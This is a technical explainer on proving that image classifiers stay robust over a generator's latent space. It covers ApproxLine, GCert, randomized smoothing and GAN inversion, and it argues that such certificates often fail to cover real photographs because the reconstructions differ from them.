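# Certifying classifiers around real images with invertible generators and normalizing flows

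## What a certificate over a generator's latent space says about a real image

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input in a stated set. Here, the classifiers are neural networks that take an image and return a label, such as "smiling" or "stop sign". Their answers can change after an alteration that no person would notice, or after an ordinary one such as snow on a road sign. Testing can find these failures but cannot rule them out, because even a narrow set of altered images is far too large to check one by one. Some researchers now describe the set with a generative model, a network that produces images, which lets them certify classifiers against changes of pose, age or lighting. The difficulty is that this set contains only images the generator can produce, and a real photograph may not be one of them.

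### Certificates, soundness and completeness

A classifier f assigns a label f(x) to an image x, represented as a list of pixel values. The most studied certificates cover a ball around x, which contains every image x′ whose distance ‖x′ − x‖ from x is below some radius ε. The distance may be the ordinary straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm) or the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), poses the problem as finding the smallest value, anywhere in the ball, of the network's score for the correct label minus its score for a rival label. If this minimum is above zero for every rival, f assigns the correct label throughout the ball and the certificate holds.

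A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one. Finding the exact minimum makes a verifier complete, but Li and colleagues point out that this task is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Many verifiers therefore compute a lower bound instead. They enclose everything a layer can output in a simpler, larger set, then pass that set to the next layer.

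A verifier that records only a range for each quantity can overestimate the set of possible outputs. For example, suppose a network computes a − a from an input a between 0 and 1, so the result is always 0. The verifier subtracts the range [0, 1] from the range [0, 1] and gets [−1, 1], which is correct but nearly useless. If the oversized set still satisfies the property, the property holds. Otherwise, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains, the verifier returns "unknown", even where the network is robust. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a genuine counterexample.

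Verification can take a long time, even for small image classifiers trained specifically for certifiable robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of α,β-CROWN, the first-place verifier, on 60,000 tasks involving such classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, it ran out of time on 2,994 of them.

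A certifier that is sound on paper can still be unsound in code. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) shows that earlier certifiers were unsound in some circumstances and that an attacker could exploit this. The competition penalizes unsoundness heavily, awarding 10 points for a correct result and deducting 150 for an incorrect one. One of its benchmarks, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find, so a verifier that certifies those instances is shown to be unsound.

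Unlike the deterministic certificates so far, those from randomized smoothing hold with a stated confidence. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to x many times, classifies each noisy copy with the original network and returns the most common label. If that label's probability under noise is at least p, with p above one half, the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every input within distance σΦ⁻¹(p) of x. Here σ is the scale of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give a radius of about 0.64. Because p is estimated from samples, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) sets this chance at 0.1 percent. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

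### What pixel distance misses

Certified balls tend to be small. One benchmark in the 2026 competition lets each colour value in a photograph change by up to 1/255, a single step on the usual 256-level scale. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, describe most certification work as aiming to capture invisible changes. Radii of this order suit that aim, but a turning head is a visible change.

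If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black. The shifted picture is as far from the original in pixel distance as two pictures can be, yet a viewer sees the same stripes. The effect is less extreme in photographs, but *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or translation can produce a large distance even when it is almost invisible to people. It adds that some changes people see at once produce only a small distance.

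A bigger ball does not help, because it contains every image within its radius. In examples that *Variational Diffusion Auto-encoder* (2023) reproduces, a photograph of something else is closer to the reference image than a slightly altered copy of the reference is. Any ball around the reference that contains the altered copy therefore also contains the other photograph, so a good classifier should not give the same answer throughout the ball.

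Niazi and colleagues stay in pixel space but change the certified set from a ball to an ellipsoid centred on x itself. They argue that natural variation is large along a few directions and negligible along most others, so they stretch the smoothing noise along the directions in which the 500 nearest training images differ. On a smile classifier for celebrity faces, with σ = 0.5, they certified the correct answer for 92 percent of 100 test images, against 45 percent with equal noise in all directions. These figures are not directly comparable, because the same σ stands for a different amount of noise in each method.

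An ellipsoid is also convex, so if it contains two images, it contains every pixel-by-pixel blend of them. Mirman and colleagues point out that this is a problem for pose, because blending a face turned to the left with the same face turned to the right produces a double exposure, not a face looking straight ahead. A proof that has to cover this blend may fail because of how the classifier handles the double exposure, even if it handles every real pose correctly.

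Some visible changes can be described by a formula, such as rotation, which moves each pixel to a position given by sines and cosines. There is no such formula for changes in weather or the opening of an eye. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) write that real-world changes are often "virtually impossible to write down as a formal set of equations".

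A generator can replace the missing equations. It is a network D that turns a list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image D(z). The set of all such codes is its latent space. In a well-trained generator of faces, nearby codes usually give similar faces, and a step in a suitable direction may age the face or turn the head. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, express changes in weather, artistic style and facial features as directions in latent space. The generator maps a short line segment in this space, defined by its two endpoints, to a curved path of images that would be very hard to specify pixel by pixel.

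### Three kinds of generator

Certifying variations of a photograph first requires a latent code for it. An encoder is a map E that turns an image into a code.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes both networks, and neither is an encoder. A GAN alone therefore doesn't determine whether encoding an image and then decoding it returns the same image.

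A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder E and a decoder D. Encoding an image x and then decoding it returns an image D(E(x)) that is similar to x but generally not identical. The difference between the two is the reconstruction error, usually measured as the distance ‖x − D(E(x))‖.

A normalizing flow is a generator built from invertible layers, with a latent space of the same dimension as the image. Its encoder is the decoder run backwards, so encoding and then decoding returns the same image. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason for choosing a flow called Glow over GANs and VAEs.

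### The certified set and the photograph

Let x be a real image and Z a set of codes around E(x). Z may be a ball, {z′ : ‖z′ − E(x)‖ ≤ ε}, or a segment, {E(x) + t·a : |t| ≤ ε}, where a is the direction that changes some attribute such as age. The certified property is

f(D(z′)) = c for every z′ in Z,

where c is one fixed label. Generator and classifier are both networks, and the output of D is the input of f, so a verifier can treat the pair as one longer network whose input is a code. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, join the two in just this way, with a generator that takes the original image as a second input. The 2026 competition has a benchmark of the same design. It asks verifiers to prove that a classifier of handwritten digits is right on every image that a generator produces from a latent ball, where the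 ball stands for different amounts of slant.

The certified set is D(Z), the set of all images D(z′) with z′ in Z. The property depends on the photograph x only through the centre of Z, and the certificate covers x exactly when x lies in D(Z).

One half of that claim is immediate, since if x = D(z₀) for some z₀ in Z, then f(x) = f(D(z₀)) = c. For the other half, suppose that x lies outside D(Z), and consider a second classifier that agrees with f on D(Z) but gives x a label other than c. The certified property involves only images in D(Z), so it holds for this classifier too and therefore cannot determine the label of x. Real networks are continuous, but the argument still works if Z is closed and bounded and D is continuous, because there is then a gap between x and D(Z) in which the second classifier's scores can change.

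Incomplete verifiers prove the property using an enclosure larger than D(Z), and this enclosure might contain x even if D(Z) does not. Anyone relying on that would have to check it separately for each image.

The certificate is meant to guarantee how the classifier behaves on variations of x, such as the same person at another age, since f(x) itself can be found by running the classifier. When D(E(x)) differs from x, the images in D(Z) are variations of D(E(x)) instead. If the reconstruction has lost a scar or an earring that the classifier responds to, the guarantee concerns a somewhat different face.

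Certifying only generated images avoids the problem of reconstruction, because their latent codes are already known. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, applying randomized smoothing in the latent spaces of two GANs, one of which generates birds. They test on generated images for which their two kinds of classifier agree, and use the shared prediction as the reference label. This suits their aim of comparing the classifiers, and they claim no universal guarantee, but their certificates do not cover real photographs.

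### Two inverse identities

For a photograph to belong to the certified set, it is enough that E(x) lies in Z and that

D(E(x)) = x.

Another identity looks similar and does a different job:

E(D(z)) = z.

The first condition, D(E(x)) = x, means that encoding a real image and decoding the result returns the same image, so the certified set contains it. The second, E(D(z)) = z, means that a generated image encodes back to the code it came from. Neither condition implies the other. For example, the first holds without the second if an "image" is a single number x, a code is a pair of numbers, D(z₁, z₂) = z₁ and E(x) = (x, 0). Every image comes back unchanged, but the code (3, 5) decodes to 3, which encodes to (3, 0).

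The second identity matters when the certified classifier contains the encoder. Peychev and colleagues build such a model, which in simplified form computes C(E(x)), where C assigns a label to a code. If C gives one label on all of Z, the model's answer for x is certified, because E(x) is in Z. Given a generated variation D(z′), however, the model encodes the image again and classifies E(D(z′)). If E(D(z′)) differs from z′, it may fall outside Z, where C's label is not certified. A bijective generator pairs every image with exactly one code and every code with exactly one image, so it satisfies both identities when E is its inverse. Some certification systems rely on only one of the identities, and others rely on both.

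Neither identity ensures that the generator models the world accurately. A flow can reproduce a photograph perfectly and still model how faces age poorly. Wu and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as good as the generator in the specification. They suggest inspecting counterexamples to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This helps when a proof fails but does not expose a bad generator when the proof succeeds. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats the mismatch between specification and reality as common in formal verification and often unavoidable.

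### A generator that can only produce a line

A case with two-pixel images shows how a true certificate can miss a real input. Let the generator take one number t and return

G(t) = (t, t).

The generator's range, the set of all images it can produce, is the diagonal line on which both pixels are equal. The classifier outputs "positive" if the second pixel exceeds 0.5 and "negative" otherwise. The real input is x = (1, 0.4).

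No value of t produces x, because the two coordinates of x differ. The generator comes closest at the t that minimizes the squared distance (t − 1)² + (t − 0.4)². The derivative, 2(t − 1) + 2(t − 0.4), is zero at t = 0.7, so the nearest reconstruction is (0.7, 0.7). The reconstruction error is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = √0.18, or about 0.42.

Now let Z be all t from 0.6 to 0.8, an interval centred on the code 0.7. Every image in G(Z) has a second coordinate of at least 0.6, which exceeds 0.5, so a verifier can certify "positive" for the whole interval. This certificate is true, but it does not apply to x, which has a second coordinate of 0.4 and which the classifier labels "negative".

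Widening the interval does not fix this. The certificate holds for any interval above t = 0.5, but none of the resulting sets contains x. The smallest box around G(Z), the square with both coordinates between 0.6 and 0.8, does not contain x either. The same problem can occur when the reconstruction error is small. The input (0.53, 0.49) is less than 0.03 from its nearest reconstruction, (0.51, 0.51), but the classifier labels the reconstruction "positive" and the input "negative".

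Suppose the encoder maps each image to the latent value of its nearest reconstruction, E(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2. Then E(G(t)) = t for every t, so the second identity holds. But G(E(x)) = x fails for every image off the diagonal, because the single latent number stores the average of the two pixels and not their difference.

A second latent number s can hold that difference if the generator is D(t, s) = (t + s, t − s). Its inverse is E(x₁, x₂) = ((x₁ + x₂)/2, (x₁ − x₂)/2), and both identities now hold everywhere. The code of x is (0.7, 0.3), which decodes exactly to (1, 0.4). As t varies from 0.6 to 0.8 as before, with s fixed at 0.3, the second coordinate of the decoded image runs from 0.3 to 0.5. The verifier can again certify a constant answer over this range of t, but the answer is now "negative", and x is one of the images it covers.

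## ApproxLine: certifying images decoded by an autoencoder

ApproxLine, a verifier that Mirman and colleagues introduced in 2020, certifies a classifier along a line of latent codes, like the interval in the two-pixel example, but its codes belong to faces. Take a photograph x of someone facing slightly to one side, and let x* be its mirror image. An autoencoder, which is an encoder and a decoder that learn together to reproduce images, gives the two pictures the codes e₁ = E(x) and e₂ = E(x*). The segment between them contains every code

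e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), with α from 0 to 1.

The images decoded from these codes, in order, tend to show the head turning from one side to the other. A classifier's prediction of whether the person is bald should not change as the head turns, and ApproxLine is meant to prove that it doesn't.

If the classifier's answer changes somewhere on the segment, ApproxLine can still bound the fraction of the segment on which the answer is right. Mirman and colleagues call this a probabilistic guarantee, because the fraction is also the chance that a code picked uniformly from the segment decodes to an image the classifier gets right. The bounds themselves are certain, unlike the guarantees of randomized smoothing.

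Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) published a later version of the verifier, called GenProve, in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*. It offers both kinds of guarantee, and Yuan and colleagues use it for the probabilistic bounds in their system.

### How segments and boxes pass through the layers

The networks here alternate between affine layers, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant, and ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. An affine layer maps a straight segment to another straight segment, so the verifier only has to compute where the two endpoints land. ReLU bends the segment wherever a coordinate crosses zero. If the verifier cuts the segment at those points, each piece stays straight, and the path through latent space becomes a chain of segments that describes the layer's output exactly.

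ExactLine, an earlier method by Sotoudeh and Thakur, works this way through the whole network. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. This growth caused little trouble in classifiers, but a decoder has to turn a straight line of codes into a complicated path of images, and Mirman and colleagues note that better decoders produce more pieces.

ApproxLine therefore replaces some runs of short neighbouring segments with a box, which records only the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. It then passes the boxes through later layers using interval arithmetic, the range calculation that gave [−1, 1] for a − a. It leaves long segments alone because a box around a long diagonal segment would include many points far from it. ApproxLine reduces to ExactLine if it uses no boxes, and to interval arithmetic if it starts with a single box around the initial segment.

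Each piece also has a weight, the share of the original codes that lead to it. Cutting a segment divides its weight between the parts, and merging pieces into a box adds their weights. At the output, the lower bound is the total weight of the pieces entirely inside the region where the classifier is right. The upper bound also includes pieces partly inside that region. ApproxLine can tighten both bounds by cutting a segment exactly where the classifier's answer changes, so the gap between them comes only from boxes that cross the region's boundary.

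Mirman and colleagues give an example with two-pixel images. The decoder maps the segment of codes to a chain through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The chain's four pieces have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The second piece is much shorter than the first but has the same weight, because a piece's weight is the share of the codes that map to it, regardless of its length in image space.

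The classifier begins with a ReLU, which sets the negative first coordinates to zero. The first and third pieces cross zero at their midpoints, so each splits into two pieces of weight 0.1, and the chain now has six pieces. The first five lie close together. ApproxLine puts them in one box, with a first coordinate between 0 and 1 and a second between 2 and 4.5. The weight of the box is

0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6.

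The last piece, from (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2), remains a segment of weight 0.4. Storing the box and the segment takes four points instead of the seven needed for the exact chain.

A matrix multiplication then produces scores for two classes, the first of which is correct. The first score is higher everywhere in the box, so the box contributes its full 0.6. The segment contains a point with scores 2.75 and 3, which is misclassified, so the segment contributes nothing to the simple lower bound. The certified lower bound is therefore 0.6. The simple upper bound is 1, because the segment starts at a corner of the box, where the correct class scores higher. A deterministic certificate for the whole path is impossible because the segment is exact, so the misclassified point is a real decoded image rather than an error introduced by the approximation.

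### Results on faces and digits

The main experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young", at 64 × 64 pixels. The classifier was an attribute detector with 24,676 neurons, and the decoder had 74,128. Mirman and colleagues trained two kinds of autoencoder, a VAE and CycleAE, with codes of either 32 or 64 numbers. CycleAE adapts a method for translating between two styles of image so that it translates between images and random codes, and it is trained adversarially, like a GAN.

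The verifiers were compared on a CycleAE with 32-number codes, using 100 pairs of photographs with matching attribute labels. Each verifier computed lower and upper bounds on the fraction of each segment where the detector's answer stayed the same, averaged over attributes and pairs. A method that ran out of memory or exceeded 60 seconds was given the bounds [0, 1], which carry no information. ApproxLine's lower and upper bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average, and it took under 30 seconds.

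Exact analysis often exhausted the graphics card's memory. Sampling, which decodes random codes and counts how many of the images the classifier gets right, often ran out of time. It had to estimate the fraction of right answers to within an interval 0.002 wide with 99.99 percent confidence, which takes roughly 700,000 decoded images when the true fraction is 0.95. A verifier based on zonotopes, a family of convex shapes, was the fastest but proved nothing, because any convex set that contains the path also contains blends of the images on it.

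Exact analysis did better on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the networks were smaller. The layers listed in the paper total 14,512 neurons for the decoder and 4,804 for the detector, although the main text gives higher figures. Exact analysis finished on all 100 pairs with perfect precision, but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. Two zonotope methods again proved nothing. ApproxLine's advantage over exact analysis therefore comes partly from using less memory, and the graphics card in these experiments had 12 gigabytes.

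For the turning head, Mirman and colleagues proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed constant along the whole segment. The other eight failed because the detector's answer changed, not because the bounds were loose. In another test, they added a moustache to a face by moving its code along a direction computed from about 80,000 training images. They proved that 30 attributes stayed constant, including "bald" and "young". The attribute "no beard" kept its correct value on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment.

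These bounds are extremely tight and show what the verifier can do. But each test started from a single photograph, so they provide little evidence of how often the detector fails on faces in general.

### The endpoints are reconstructions

Written out, the deterministic certificate for the turning head is

f(D(e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁))) = c for every α from 0 to 1.

At α = 0 the classifier receives D(e₁) = D(E(x)), and at α = 1 it receives D(e₂). The certificate is therefore sure to cover the photographs x and x* only if the decoder exactly inverts the encoder at those two points. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) also point this out in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*.

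The comparison of verifiers measures consistency against the detector's answer on D(e₁), which is itself a reconstruction. If the decoder has dropped an earring, the detector can answer "no earrings" along the whole segment, and the attribute still counts as perfectly consistent.

Mirman and colleagues print a few photographs next to their reconstructions, so readers can compare them by eye. They do not measure or bound the reconstruction error.

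### Why a VAE does not return the same image

A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, while the codes in these experiments contain 32 or 64. The decoder can therefore produce only a thin surface within the space of all images, just as the two-pixel generator could produce only a line. Exact reconstruction would require every photograph to lie on that surface, but sensor noise alone changes pixels independently and pushes photographs off it. *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders* (2023) also concludes from the code's smaller dimension that perfect reconstruction is impossible, and that the training loss determines which features are preserved.

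In the two-pixel example, the images (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) share the code 0.7. If they are equally common, the output with the smallest expected squared error is their average, (0.7, 0.7), which is what the generator returned. *Towards Deeper Understanding of Variational Autoencoding Models* (2017) derives the general rule that, with squared error as the loss, the best reconstruction from a code is the average of the images that share it, and the expected squared error is the sum of their pixel variances. Here each pixel has variance 0.09, so the sum is 0.18, the squared error found earlier.

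A VAE would average images even if its codes were wider, because during training its encoder computes a centre and a spread for each image, and the decoder receives a random code from that distribution. Different images can therefore produce the same code. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the best decoder output for such a code is an average over all the images that might have produced it.

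*AVAE* (2020) illustrates the effect with a sharp edge between a dark and a light area. If the code gives the edge's position only approximately, each pixel near the edge might be dark or light, so the decoder does best by outputting a shade in between, and the edge blurs. Switching off the randomness after training doesn't sharpen the edge, because the decoder has already learned to produce averages.

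The encoder could avoid the overlap by shrinking the spread to almost nothing, but the loss makes that expensive. Training a VAE maximizes

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures how faithfully x is reconstructed from a random code z. The second measures how far the distribution of codes for x, q(z|x), is from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard normal. For a single latent number with mean 0 and standard deviation s, this penalty is ½(s² − 1 − ln s²). It is zero at s = 1, about 4.1 at s = 0.01, and grows without limit as s approaches zero and the code becomes perfectly precise. The penalty is zero for every image only if all images have the same distribution of codes, in which case the code contains no information about the image.

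The penalty is meant to keep the latent space regular enough that codes between those of training images also decode to plausible pictures. ApproxLine depends on this because almost all of its segment consists of such intermediate codes. Giving more weight to fidelity can make the pictures decoded from them less plausible. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) compares two models of CelebA faces. One produces blurry reconstructions and new faces of similar quality. The other reconstructs faces fairly clearly, but the new faces it generates are blurry and unrealistic.

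CycleAE has a different loss, so the argument about random codes and the penalty applies only to the VAE. However, CycleAE's codes are just as narrow, and its training does not force exact reconstruction.

Larger autoencoders have reduced the reconstruction error but not removed it. *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of fidelity, of 35.90 decibels on varied photographs and 43.10 on high-resolution faces. These correspond to typical errors of about 4 and 1.8 steps on the usual 256-level colour scale. The competition benchmark allows each colour value to change by only one step (1/255), so a pixel ball of that radius around a typical reconstruction would not contain the photograph, even with one of the most faithful autoencoders of 2026. Such a model is also much larger than the networks in ApproxLine's tests. A 256 × 256 colour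 image has 196,608 output values, about twice the number of neurons in the CelebA decoder and detector combined.

These newer systems still face a conflict between fidelity and a usable latent space. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-way trade-off between compression, fidelity and how easily another model can learn the latent space. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) compared 27 systems for generating CT scans, and the one with the most faithful autoencoder ranked only 22nd for the realism of its generated images. Among 24 systems for chest X-rays, the one with the most faithful autoencoder ranked third, so the severity of the conflict depends on the data.

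### Testing a classifier on plausible poses

A reconstruction is usually a recognizable face, so a face classifier should handle it. If the classifier's prediction changes when that face turns, its developers have found a weakness, even if the face doesn't match a particular photograph. ApproxLine is a demanding test for such weaknesses because it covers every code on the segment. If the classifier failed on one thousandth of the segment, 1,000 random samples would miss the failure 37 percent of the time.

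Someone who trusts the classifier can also use the method to test the generator. Mirman and colleagues did this with the turning head and found that the CycleAE with 64-number codes kept the most attributes constant. If neither network is trustworthy, a certificate still proves that the two are consistent with each other.

None of these proofs guarantees that the decoded images show a turning head, and a segment might pass through a change of hairstyle or an implausible face. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* recommends that people validate the changes a generative model has learned as well as any counterexamples. For ApproxLine, that means looking at images decoded from points along the segment before relying on a certificate about pose.

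## GCert: certifying GAN images when the GAN has no inverse

ApproxLine's segments run between the codes of two photographs, and an encoder supplies both codes. GCert, which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2023, starts from a single image and moves its code in a direction that makes a change such as closing the eyes or adding fog. Most of the generators in its tests are GANs, which have no encoder. To certify variations of a photograph, GCert first needs a code from which the GAN would produce that photograph, but usually none exists.

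### From an image to a segment of codes

GCert takes an image x, a direction v in latent space and a maximum extent δ. Line 4 of its certification procedure, Algorithm 2 in the paper, sets

z = G⁻¹(x),

the code that the generator G turns into x. The code of the most altered image is z′ = z + δv, and the segment from z to z′ contains the codes of all the milder versions. A verifier passes this segment through G and then through the classifier f, much as ApproxLine does, and checks f's answer along the resulting path.

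GCert can hand the segment to different verifiers, including ExactLine for complete certification and GenProve for probabilistic bounds.

GCert improves on earlier verifiers by being complete. The rotated versions of an image form a curve in pixel space, and earlier verifiers were incomplete because they enclosed that curve in a larger set. GCert represents the rotations as a straight segment of codes, which ExactLine can follow without approximation. The result is exact for the images generated from that segment, even if the first one differs from the original photograph.

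To find the directions, GCert uses the generator's Jacobian J, the matrix that gives the change in each pixel for a small change in each latent number. For a small step,

G(z + δv) ≈ G(z) + δJv.

A singular value decomposition of the Jacobian J yields perpendicular directions in latent space whose effects on the image are also perpendicular. Yuan and colleagues aim for independence, meaning that a step along one direction should cause only the intended change. For a local change, the user marks a region by hand, and GCert removes from the direction whatever would alter the rest of the image. In the documentation of GCert's code, *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, the region for the eyes is a rectangle 115 pixels wide and 20 high in a 256 × 256 face image. The Jacobian describes the generator only near z, so independence may weaken over a long step.

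A generator can produce only the kinds of changes that its training images contain. To allow rotations of up to 30 degrees, Yuan and colleagues add copies of the training images rotated by 30 degrees and rely on the generator to fill in the angles between. They create rain and fog with an image-processing library that simulates weather, so a certificate for fog applies to simulated fog.

### Results on digits, faces and roads

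On MNIST digits, Yuan and colleagues used complete certification to find how far an image could be rotated before the classifier's answer changed. These limits ranged from 41.1 to 90.0 degrees. Convolutional layers, greater depth and training on altered images all made classifiers more robust.

The face-recognition network takes two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. Yuan and colleagues computed lower and upper bounds for changes to different facial attributes and found that the network was most sensitive to changes around the eyes. Certifying over a pixel ball cannot produce this kind of finding, because no direction in the ball corresponds to eyes.

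They also certified driving networks under rain and fog. Artistic styles and weather filters disrupted predictions more than geometric changes such as rotation, which were not a major concern. They relate this to the known tendency of image classifiers to rely on texture. Local changes to a face also disrupted predictions, possibly because they can alter the features that identify a person.

These comparisons can reveal weaknesses even if every image in them is synthetic, but a guarantee about a particular photograph depends on line 4.

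### How the code was obtained

In a footnote, Yuan and colleagues call the mapping from images to codes "straightforward and well-studied" and cite VAEs and Glow as having it by design. Of these, only Glow has an exact inverse. For GANs, the footnote cites HFGI, which finds an approximate inverse. They evaluated the generators DCGAN, WGAN, BigGAN, StyleGAN and CycleGAN, none of which has an exact inverse.

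The accompanying material does not close this gap. The code's documentation shows how to compute G(z + δv) once z is known. Its routines for rotating an image or adding fog take a record that already contains an image x and a code z, but the documentation does not explain how the two were matched. The basic test in the artifact appendix by Yuan and colleagues trains a generator but does not invert one. Neither document reports a reconstruction error.

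The conference slides label G(z), not x, as the "original input". Under that definition, the certificate is sound because G(z) is one end of the certified segment. The original input is then a generated image if z was sampled at random, or the reconstruction of a photograph if z was estimated from one.

### What continuity does and does not guarantee

Yuan and colleagues require the generator to be continuous in a strong sense. With positive constants a and b, the condition has the form

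a‖z − z′‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ b‖z − z′‖.

The upper bound keeps small changes in the code from causing large changes in the image. The lower bound ensures that different codes give different images, so G⁻¹ is well defined on the generator's range. A given photograph may still lie outside that range.

The two-pixel generator G(t) = (t, t) meets the condition with a = b = √2, because the distance between two of its images is always √2 times the distance between their codes. It still cannot produce the image (1, 0.4), whose pixels differ. Continuity supports the identity E(G(z)) = z, but certifying a photograph x requires G(E(x)) = x.

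In practice, GCert encourages continuity during training instead of proving it afterwards. The documentation describes a penalty that draws two random codes, z₁ and z₂, and a third code that lies a fraction γ of the way from the first to the second. The penalty is meant to compare the third code's image with the blend

(1 − γ)G(z₁) + γG(z₂).

(The sample code has a minus sign where this blend needs a plus.) A generator that returned the same grey square for every code would incur no penalty, so this term doesn't enforce the lower bound. It also pulls intermediate images towards pixel-by-pixel blends, which look like double exposures and are the reason convex sets are unsuitable for changes of pose. The GAN's usual training loss has to counteract both problems.

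### Why a noisy photograph lies outside the range

The upper bound in the continuity condition is a reason to doubt GCert's inverse, because when a code has fewer numbers than an image, the bound forces the generator's range to have zero volume in the space of all images.

Take a generator that turns one number between 0 and 1 into a two-pixel image, and cut the interval of codes into N equal pieces. Two codes in the same piece differ by at most 1/N, so their images are at most b/N apart, and all the images from that piece fit into a square of side b/N. The N squares together have an area of

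N × (b/N)² = b²/N,

which shrinks towards zero as N grows. The range fits inside these squares for every N, so its area is zero. With k latent numbers and n pixel values, the same argument bounds the volume by a constant divided by Nⁿ⁻ᵏ, which again tends to zero whenever k is less than n.

The original result for GANs does not need an explicit bound b. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that if a generator is built from affine layers and simple functions applied to each coordinate, such as ReLU, its range lies in a countable union of surfaces whose dimension is at most that of the latent space. The range therefore has zero volume when the latent space has a lower dimension than the image space. The paper stresses that this is not obvious, because a continuous function of one variable, such as Peano's curve, can fill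 an entire square. The proof works because neural network layers are much better behaved than such curves.

A piecewise affine generator divides the latent space into finitely many regions and applies a matrix multiplication plus a constant on each one. A matrix can tilt or stretch a flat k-dimensional region but cannot add dimensions to it, so the generator's range is a finite union of flat pieces, each with at most k dimensions.

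Suppose that a photograph is a clean image plus random sensor noise that can move it in any direction in pixel space. The probability that the noise moves it into a given set is the integral of the noise's probability density over that set. This integral is zero for a set of zero volume, such as the generator's range, even if the clean image was in that set. *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) argues similarly that real images lie close to a low-dimensional surface but almost never exactly on it, and concludes that the set of a generator's outputs has probability zero under the distribution of real data.

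Digital photographs have whole-number colour values, so we can count possible images instead of measuring volume, and the conclusion is the same. A code of 100 numbers, stored with 32 bits each, can take at most 2³²⁰⁰ values, so the generator can produce at most that many images. Suppose noise shifts each of the 12,288 values in a 64 × 64 colour image independently to one of just two neighbouring levels with equal chance. One clean picture then has 2¹²²⁸⁸ equally likely noisy versions, and the chance that the generator can produce the one the camera recorded is at most 2⁻⁹⁰⁸⁸.

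Arjovsky and Bottou also found experimental evidence that generated and real images are easy to separate. They trained a DCGAN, froze its generator and trained a new network from scratch to tell its images from real ones. The new network's error fell quickly towards zero, even when the generator had trained for 25 epochs and its samples were "remarkably good".

*On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) comes closer still to GCert's difficulty. It considers a generator whose images form a set of lower dimension than the real images do, and proves that either the generator's Jacobian grows without bound, or the generator fails to capture the data distribution and cannot perform inversion. Yuan and colleagues bound the Jacobian to obtain continuity, which leaves only the second possibility.

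The photograph may still be close to the range, because a set of zero volume can pass extremely close to every point of interest, as a long, tangled thread can in a room. How close a GAN comes to real photographs has to be measured.

### How close GAN inversion gets

GAN inversion is the search for a code whose image resembles a given photograph. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Inversion*, define the problem as

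z* = argmin L(G(z), x),

where L measures the difference between two images, for example pixel by pixel or by a network's estimate of how different they look. The definition asks for the closest match available and does not require L to reach zero.

The most direct method starts from some code, computes how each latent number affects L, adjusts the code to reduce L and repeats. This can be accurate but requires a new search for every photograph. The search can also stop at a code that is only better than its neighbours, so its final error is only an upper limit on the photograph's distance to the range. A trained encoder is much faster because it maps any photograph to a code in one pass, but it is usually less accurate. Hybrid methods refine the encoder's code by optimization.

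*MambaStyle* (Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 inversion methods for StyleGAN, one of the generators in GCert's tests. The comparison uses the official test set of CelebA-HQ, a collection of real celebrity faces. The table gives the pixel error for five of the methods, which the paper reports as L2.

| Method | How it represents the photograph | L2 error | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
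| e4e | latent codes from an encoder | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| HFGI | latent codes plus internal features | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| PTI | an optimized code and an adjusted generator | 0.008 | 124 |
| SFE | latent codes plus internal features | 0.002 | 0.070 |
| MambaStyle | latent codes plus internal features | 0.001 | 0.023 |

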